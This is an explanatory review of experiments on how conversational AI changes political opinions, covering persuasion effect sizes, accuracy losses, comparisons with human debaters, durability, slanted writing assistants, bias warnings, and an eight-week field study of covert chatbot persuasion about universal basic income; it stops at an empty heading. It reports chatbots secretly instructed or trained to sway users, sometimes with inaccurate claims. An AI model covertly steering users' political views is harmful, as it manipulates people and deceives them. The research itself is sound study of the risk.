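Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, including taxes and jobs. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

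Larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. A developer can therefore make a chatbot more persuasive in an ordinary update, perhaps without meaning to.

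The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their best method used a second model that had learned from past conversations which replies changed minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring arguments to the individual user added less than half a point on average.

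The most effective instruction was to give a lot of facts and evidence. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from these conversations, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But the settings that made chatbots most persuasive often made their claims least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use a lot of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points (26.5 among people who initially disagreed), and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

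The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made slightly more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

These accuracy scores are less informative for some economic arguments. A fact-checker can verify that the federal minimum wage is $7.25, but economists disagree about whether raising it to $15 would eliminate many jobs.

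### Moving voters toward a candidate

People's preferences between well-known candidates seem harder to change. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They told the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the participant's views, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

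Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average political advertisement achieves. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate, and when the conversation was about policy rather than personality. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, perhaps because few voters had firm opinions on the subject.

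In the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have less information that supports those candidates. The models might also be repeating inaccurate claims from the campaigns themselves. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on this study and the one with 707 issues, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

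### Four companies' models on a $15 minimum wage

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether chatbots could change people's views on raising the American federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. This part of the study had 5,920 participants and took place in August 2025. Every chatbot argued against the increase, whatever the participant thought of it. The placebo group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page.

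The researchers ran a second experiment that November with newer models from three of the companies. This time the chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points more people took the chatbot's side than in the placebo group:

| Model in August / November | August: against $15 | November: against $15, to supporters | November: for $15, to opponents |
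|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 / Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Gemini 3 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1 / GPT-5 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| Grok 4 / Grok 4 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

Claude had the largest effect in every column. The margin of error is 2–3 points in the first two columns. Few participants opposed the increase, so the margin in the last column is about 7 points and the ranking there is uncertain. Companies have since replaced all these models.

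Audits usually find that models from these companies lean left, but in August the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage in every conversation where they were told to. A model's expressed position evidently does little to stop an operator from using it to argue the other side.

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the models were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal position. On the minimum wage, this depends on the measure. The percentages in the table count people who changed sides. On the full five-point scale, the November models moved supporters of the increase by 0.56 to 0.70 points and opponents by 0.32 to 0.52. A supporter who goes from "strongly agree" to "agree" moves one point without changing sides, so many supporters probably became less enthusiastic about the increase without turning against it. One group may also be easier to persuade than the other.

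The instruction to use many facts, which had worked best in Britain, made little difference here. In August, chatbots given this instruction shifted opinion on the minimum wage by 13.9 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for those simply told to persuade. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive in both experiments but made the GPT models less persuasive.

The researchers looked for other explanations by having a model rate the November conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Opinions changed most when the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. But a chatbot may make such a suggestion because the user already seems convinced, so the pattern does not show that the suggestion caused the change.

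### Were the chatbots better than a human advocate?

The August experiment was also meant to compare the chatbots with a 30-second campaign video against the $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault made the video appear as a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), in which the same kind of advertisement had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. After they reweighted that sample to resemble the new one, the estimate fell to 5.9 points, compared with an average of 13.6 points for the chatbots.

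This is a large correction for two samples whose average characteristics differed only slightly. Without it, the chatbots' lead is 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4, so they probably still did better, but perhaps not by much. The comparison on immigration is more reliable because both treatments were in the same experiment, where the chatbots' effect was 20.3 percentage points and the video's was 13.5.

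These results also compare a conversation of several minutes with an advertisement of less than a minute. They can help a campaign decide how to spend its money, but they don't show that a chatbot argues better than a person given the same amount of time.

### Correcting beliefs about the economy

In another experiment on economic beliefs, the chatbot argued for its version of the consensus among economists. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that a government in financial difficulty should balance its budget like a household. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1.

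Agreement with the belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of this drop would have happened without any persuasion, because the researchers selected people who had just expressed the belief. They had no placebo conversation to measure how much of the drop this explained.

The experiment did randomize what participants read beforehand. Some saw a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the other side. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 28%. People who saw it wrote more and argued back more. Publicity about a chatbot's slant may therefore weaken its influence, although most of the effect remained even when the warning came just before the conversation.

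### Chatbots against debate champions and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) made a fairer comparison with human persuaders by having people and chatbots hold the same kind of text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament among online workers. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

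| Persuader | Effect on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

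Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage over the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Debaters might do better in spoken conversation, because people speak faster than they type.

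Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the persuader said was inaccurate.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained after the same interval. In the older study by Chen and colleagues, 57% of a chatbot's effect on support for helping undocumented immigrants pay for college remained after five weeks. The effect of a three-minute video of a human advocate faded by almost exactly the same proportion.

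Most of the effect disappears over a longer period. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants who had talked with debaters, canvassers or AI 5 to 10 months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Some of the effect lasted for months, which suggests that people were not just trying to please the researchers. But a campaign that relied on one conversation would have to hold it shortly before the vote. Chen, Kalla and Le asked for opinions only right after the conversation, so nobody measured how long the minimum wage effects lasted.

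### From opinions to actions

People who change their answers in a survey may not act on their new views. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including child poverty and nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked with the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

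The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is possible.

Comparing the chatbot's instructions gives better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Telling the chatbot to present facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot that defends unions might therefore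 get people who already support them to sign a petition without convincing many skeptics.

The June 2026 study also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

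### Paying people to listen

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments to talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Ordinary users choose their own subjects, can leave at any time, and usually talk to a chatbot without such instructions, so measuring the influence of an unintended slant requires different experiments. Even hidden instructions to persuade may work differently in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this in the field.

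It is hard to get people to start a political conversation with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues advertised such a conversation on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

They estimated that chatbots would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for online video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect outside the survey while advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

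## Experiments on slanted chatbots that are not trying to persuade

An ordinary chatbot may give a slanted answer about whether unions are good for workers even though nobody told it to change the user's mind. Experiments on this kind of slant are much rarer than experiments on deliberate persuasion. No published study appears to have tested whether pro-union or anti-capitalist answers change readers' opinions. The closest evidence comes from chatbot conversations about taxes, a city budget and presidential candidates, and from writing assistants that suggest opinionated text.

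### Unsteered models on taxes

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's natural lean changes people's opinions on taxes, gun control, immigration and policing. Each of 1,523 Americans considered one policy proposal per topic. They were randomly assigned either to give their opinion immediately or to discuss the proposal with a chatbot for three minutes first.

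The researchers collected the positions of 43 models and picked the most conservative and most liberal ones on each topic. In some conversations, they gave the model a hidden instruction to argue a side. In others, they told the same model only to stay on topic and behave naturally. They instructed another chatbot to present both sides.

Models that were not instructed to argue had an effect of −0.2 percentage points, which is practically zero. Instructing them to argue moved people 10.6 points further. Talking with the balanced chatbot made no detectable difference compared with no conversation. The study's abstract reports that people shifted toward a model's position by 3.5 points on average, but this figure combines conversations with and without instructions to argue, and the ones with instructions account for the shift.

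Of the four topics, the effect was largest for taxes. But that result also combines both kinds of conversation, so it doesn't show that a chatbot's natural lean changes views on taxes.

A small effect is still possible. The study compares the odds of choosing the conservative side after talking with a conservative-leaning model and after talking with a liberal-leaning one. If 52% choose it in the first case and 48% in the second, the odds ratio is:

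(52 ÷ 48) ÷ (48 ÷ 52) = 1.17

For unsteered models, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.82 to 1.17, so the data are consistent with a gap of about 4 points on an evenly divided question. The smallest odds ratio the researchers had registered as meaningful was about 1.56, or a gap of 11 points, which is larger than the margin in many elections.

The participants may also have seen little slant. The researchers measured each model's lean from its one-word answers while role-playing an American voter, and models can behave differently in conversation. In a separate test, Aldahoul and colleagues put political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models. Three other models classified 64% to 80% of the answers as neutral, but most of those on economic inequality as liberal. The finding of no effect may therefore not apply to a chatbot that usually presents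 one side, as GPT-5.5 did in the Washington Post's audit.

### Unmodified models and presidential candidates

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found an effect from models that had not been told to persuade. Before Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race, 695 registered voters exchanged five rounds of messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about Biden's and Donald Trump's policies. Another 240 wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a chatbot. Before and after the task, everyone divided 100% of their support between the two candidates.

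All three models favored Biden in conversation, whichever candidate the user supported. Average support for Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4% among people who talked with the models. Compared with the writing group, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

The study emphasizes a larger number, an increase in Biden's lead from 0.7% to 4.6%. This measure counts anyone above 50% as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moves from 50% to 51% adds a whole vote. Among people who started at exactly 50%, 24% moved toward Biden. Biden's supporters barely changed, but they had little room to move because their average was already 93%.

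It is unclear whether the models' slant caused the shift. More pro-Biden answers were associated with larger shifts toward Biden among undecided voters, but not among Trump supporters. GPT-4 Turbo was the least pro-Biden of the three models and had the largest estimated effect, though the differences between models were within the margin of error. The experiment also had no balanced chatbot for comparison. Some voters may have shifted simply because they learned something about Biden's policies that they liked.

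These results are consistent with the experiment on taxes. Its confidence interval includes an effect of about 2 points, and a choice between "support" and "oppose" doesn't show when someone becomes slightly less sure.

### A partisan model and a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a much stronger slant. They added hidden text to each message to make GPT-3.5 liberal or conservative, with further instructions for particular topics. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, while the liberal version always took one. The slant was therefore stronger than a chatbot's ordinary lean but fell short of an instruction to persuade.

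The 299 participants, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the model a plan, discussed its feedback and submitted a final version. The table shows how the budget shares changed, in percentage points, when the model's politics were the opposite of the participant's:

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
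|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The changes in education spending differed significantly from those of people who used the neutral model. The evidence is weaker for welfare, the most clearly economic of the four services. There, the difference from the neutral group was significant only when the model shared the participant's politics, and it narrowly missed significance in the two cases in the table.

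Nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion of the budget. Some may have taken its advice about an imaginary city without changing their views on welfare. The budget's total was also fixed, so nobody had to choose between higher taxes and a smaller government.

In another task, the same people used the model to learn about unfamiliar issues, such as multifamily housing. On the issues that liberals tend to support, the neutral model moved members of both parties toward the liberal position, and the liberal model did not move them any further. Four in five participants began by asking what the issue was, so the explanation itself may have persuaded them. An experiment on slant therefore needs a neutral chatbot as well as a group without any chatbot.

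### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

A slanted model can also influence people who never ask it a political question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions for continuing their sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to favor one side.

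People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as those who wrote alone. Each assistant also shifted answers to a later survey toward its side, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In that survey, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Laziness explains only part of the change in what people wrote. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the assistant also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Few participants noticed the slant, with 10% calling the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant shared their view, compared with 30% when it opposed their view.

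In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this work with two experiments involving 2,582 people. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting by people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

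None of these subjects is economic, and the slant was deliberately strong. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary email program that completes "Unions are" would probably favor one side much less consistently.

### How a slant could change a mind

An answer about unions can be slanted by which arguments it includes, for example if it lists three benefits but leaves out membership dues. It can also be slanted by how it frames a fact, such as whether it describes a strike as workers using their voice or as a disruption for customers. Users may repeat the chatbot's wording and later defend it as their own, or trust the answer because they assume a computer program has no political side.

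Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to isolate the effect of framing. They gave three chatbots the same facts about American defense spending. One appealed to values that favor cuts, another appealed to values that favor increases, and the third was neutral. Among the 336 participants, each slanted chatbot shifted spending preferences in the direction it favored, compared with the neutral one.

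But the chatbot that favored cuts also proposed spending the money on education and healthcare, which added an argument as well as changing the frame. The researchers designed both slanted chatbots to influence people. More than a third of the original recruits did not complete the study or meet its requirements.

Fisher and colleagues found a similar pattern in their budget conversations. The liberal and conservative models used much the same persuasion techniques but different frames, such as fairness or security. This finding doesn't show which differences in the models' answers influenced people.

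Writing assistants probably influence people's opinions partly by getting them to use the suggested wording. Jakesch and colleagues point to self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm opinions infer them partly from their own behavior, including what they have just written. This explanation can't be complete if people who reject the suggestions also change their minds. Participants in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, so people who reject every suggestion should be among the hardest to influence.

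None of these experiments isolates the effect of which arguments a chatbot presents. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain their whole result, because the assistant influenced people's writing from the first sentence instead of gradually. But a single suggestion could remind someone of a good argument before they finish their first sentence. A cleaner test would show people true statements about unions, all in the same neutral style, and vary only which statements they see.

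Knowing that a text comes from AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, in Tech Policy Press, found little evidence that ChatGPT's identity as the source explained its persuasiveness. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, in PsyPost, describes an experiment that attributed similar policy messages to a human expert or an AI model, or named no author. The messages labeled as AI-generated still persuaded people. It seems to matter more whether people believe that an AI is biased against their own party.

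### Suspicion, warnings and short lessons

DiGiuseppe and Robison, who used a chatbot to try to correct people's economic misconceptions, tested several warnings about bias. A general warning that AI systems may be biased had no detectable effect. A warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party reduced the change in opinion by 23%, and a stronger version featuring Sam Altman reduced it by 28%. With the strongest warning, 22% of people abandoned their original belief, compared with 34% who saw no warning. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

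In that experiment, the warning made some people less receptive to an accurate correction. If conservatives come to distrust chatbots as left-wing, they may discount a fair summary of research on rent control along with a slanted essay about unions.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short lesson, which worked much better than the general statement had. The lesson taught people that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side. People then discussed housing and zoning with GPT-4.1 in one experiment, and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. Across 3,208 participants, the lesson reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with no significant loss of trust in AI generally. Telling people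 which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

The experiments had no placebo conversation, so some of the change in opinion may have happened without persuasion. If so, the lesson reduced persuasion by more than 48%. But participants who had just read about manipulation may have reported smaller changes to avoid seeming gullible.

Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the 2026 study of writing assistants, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the AI's bias before or after the task and "nothing helped." People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that openly argues with them than a phrase that appears in their own essay.

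The wording of the warnings may also matter. The general statement that had no effect on economic misconceptions mentioned that designers try to make answers balanced, which could have reassured people. The lesson that worked told participants to expect one-sided information and possible manipulation.

Noticing a chatbot's slant may not protect people from its influence. In the city budget experiment, 54% of the people who used a partisan model recognized its bias, and the model influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. The groups were small, though, and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversations. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in some comparisons, but they may also have differed in education or political interest.

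Party loyalty may partly protect people from a chatbot's slant, even without a warning. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models swayed people less when arguing against their own party. They had predicted no difference, and the finding held only when they combined steered and unsteered models, so it needs replication. The budget experiment is evidence against this protection, since its partisan models also swayed supporters of the opposing party.

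The successful warnings and lessons all involved chatbots instructed to persuade. Nobody has shown that such measures would reduce the influence of an ordinary chatbot's unintended slant. Telling its users to expect manipulation could also mislead them.

### Testing a union answer

These experiments also do not show whether ordinary chatbots make people's economic opinions more moderate or better informed. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that conversations with AI reduced polarization on the war in Ukraine and on immigration, but those chatbots were trying to persuade people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* concerns an economic policy, universal basic income, but its chatbots had hidden instructions to argue for or against it.

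A direct test could randomly assign people to ask an unmodified chatbot that favors unions about unions, ask an equally informative but balanced chatbot about them, or discuss gardening with a chatbot. Researchers would need to check that the first chatbot's answers were slanted. They should also ask participants factual questions, such as how much more union members earn than similar non-union workers, to distinguish learning from a change in values.

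Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people. If the slanted chatbot moves opinion by 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, *d* is 0.08 and each group needs 2,500 people. Asking people for their opinions beforehand as well would reduce this to about 900 per group if the correlation between the first and second ratings were 0.8.

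## Political influence in everyday chatbot use

Outside an experiment, a chatbot can influence someone's view of a policy only if the subject comes up. In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service, let people use it for everyday tasks, and secretly instructed it to argue about one economic policy.

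The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. American politicians rarely discuss UBI, so the researchers expected opinions about it to be easy to change. The subject also fits naturally into conversations about wages, savings or losing a job to AI. And AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it, since OpenResearch, a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has studied cash payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

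### Three groups and eight weeks

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The service worked much like ChatGPT, with web search and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could also import a summary of their preferences from a chatbot they already used.

After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

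| Group | People | During the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | The chatbot argued against the user's view of UBI when it saw an opening | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary chatbot | The chatbot openly argued against the user's view of UBI |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary chatbot | About autumn |

The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to include at most one or two sentences about UBI per conversation, and only where they fit. The chatbot argued against UBI with 903 people, nearly all of them supporters, and for UBI with 519 people, nearly all of them opponents. People with no initial view were randomly assigned to one of these two groups. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

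In the final survey, participants rated three statements on five-point scales: that the government should provide a UBI, that it should pay all adult citizens about $1,500 a month, and that everyone should have a guaranteed income they can live on. The researchers combined the ratings and counted movement toward the chatbot's side as positive. Participants rated the statements before the conversation in the survey, to show the effect of the eight weeks, and again afterward, to show the effect of the single conversation.

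### The results

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on a yes-or-no item | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

For the last row, the researchers treated the $1,500 payment as a ballot proposal, with supporters voting yes and everyone else voting no.

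The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It reaches the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement toward the chatbot's side. On the yes-or-no item, the confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed a detectable effect either. The evidence that any effect is small is stronger, because even the upper bound, 0.07 SD, is only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

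The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, though, because participants rated the statements immediately after it, while many people in the covert group had last read an argument about UBI days or weeks earlier. The researchers canceled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

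### Why the covert effect was so small

Most participants rarely saw the chatbot mention UBI. The covert group had 92,308 conversations over eight weeks, about 65 per person, and the chatbot mentioned UBI in roughly 3.4% of them. That is about two conversations per person, and 40% of the group had no conversations in which it came up.

That share would have been higher than 40% without changes to the service. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. They estimate that reaching the same share of people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

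The researchers counted about 18 conversations per participant in which the chatbot could have brought up UBI, but it did so in only 11% of them.

To find out whether rarity explains the whole result, the researchers estimated the effect on people the arguments actually reached. By the end, 51% more of the covert group than of the other groups, in percentage points, had had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. (This is lower than the 60% who saw UBI mentioned, because some mentions did not argue that side.) If the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone else, the average effect must come entirely from this half:

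0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The researchers report 0.068; the difference is due to rounding. If the only problem were that people seldom encountered the arguments, this figure should have been close to 0.36. It is less than a fifth of that, so the arguments must also have been weak when people did encounter them.

The researchers used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group was no more persuaded. Because the effects were so small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between these groups.

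The arguments were probably weak because they were short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Someone asking for help with a budget may also pay little attention to a remark about government policy.

Some of the remaining difference may be because the effect faded over time. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD per person reached. This is still only two fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people were not a random group, since they had chosen to discuss money or work that day.

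The models were able to persuade people in a separate survey experiment, where one conversation about universal basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. These effects are in line with those in earlier experiments with paid participants.

### One-sided answers about social media

A pilot for the same project may be more informative about ordinary slanted answers than the main experiment. In July, the researchers randomly assigned the 4,423 participants to a chatbot with one of two hidden instructions, which applied only if the user brought up social media. They instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media benefits mental health and not volunteer any harms, or to give both sides roughly equal weight. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot.

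While the instructions were active, people using the one-sided chatbot were 0.17 SD more favorable to social media than people using the balanced one. That is five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks about UBI. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to 0.03 SD, too small to detect, after nine weeks.

A chatbot that lists the benefits of unions and leaves out membership dues does something similar. But the chatbot in the pilot also had instructions to persuade, including by steering web searches toward favorable evidence, so an accidental slant would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers did not register the pilot in advance. Most users would not have started a conversation about social media and mental health that week without being paid.

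### The models were better at arguing for UBI

The models raised UBI more often when told to support it than when told to oppose it, even though the two sets of instructions mirrored each other. In tests of the first draft, the chatbot raised UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when told to support it and in 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. The researchers revised the wording to close this gap, but a gap remained in real use. Participants saw UBI mentioned in an average of 3.0 conversations if their chatbot supported it and 1.8 if it opposed it.

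The remarks also differed in content. Those against UBI often began by acknowledging its benefits, while those in favor often ignored its drawbacks. This could be the same economic lean that audits find. The researchers' explanation, that arguments for UBI are easier to fit into a conversation, is also plausible. A user who worries about losing a job might welcome a possible remedy, but has no reason to want criticism of a policy nobody has mentioned.

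The covert effect was 0.057 SD among opponents of UBI and 0.022 SD among supporters. In the open conversations, where the chatbot always made its case, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 SD compared with 0.22). So opponents were not easier to persuade in general. A company trying to influence users covertly might find it easier to push them in the direction its model already leans, though the difference between 0.057 and 0.022 could be due to chance.

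### Did users notice?

On five-point scales, the covert group agreed more than the control group that the chatbot felt biased (by 0.12 points) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, and that pushing harder would raise it. The open conversation raised perceived bias by 1.28 SD, compared with 0.12 SD for the covert version. However, the covert group trusted the service as much as the others and sent about as many messages. Participants had a financial reason to keep using it, so the experiment can't show how many would have left a commercial chatbot.

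### How far the result extends

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in everyday use. Few Americans have firm opinions on UBI, and the researchers expect smaller effects on more polarized issues or in a prominent election. Payments kept people talking to the chatbot, and the news digest and suggested questions steered them toward economics.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive or have the chatbot draw on biased sources. The instruction was deliberately restrained, participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. The participants were also more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general.

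The experiment differs most from an ordinary economic slant in scope. The chatbot in the experiment looked for chances to mention one policy, while a left lean that comes from training can affect the answer to any question about taxes, wages or rent. People would encounter that lean more often than they encountered the remarks about UBI, but each answer might be less one-sided than those of a chatbot instructed to argue.

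Velez and colleagues expect auditors to catch a company that steers its chatbot left or right on many topics at once, since more of its answers would change. Auditors should be able to catch sudden changes, such as xAI's edits to Grok's instructions, by looking for these shifts. A lean present since a chatbot's first release is harder to catch this way because auditors have no earlier version to compare it with.

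### How many people ask chatbots about politics?

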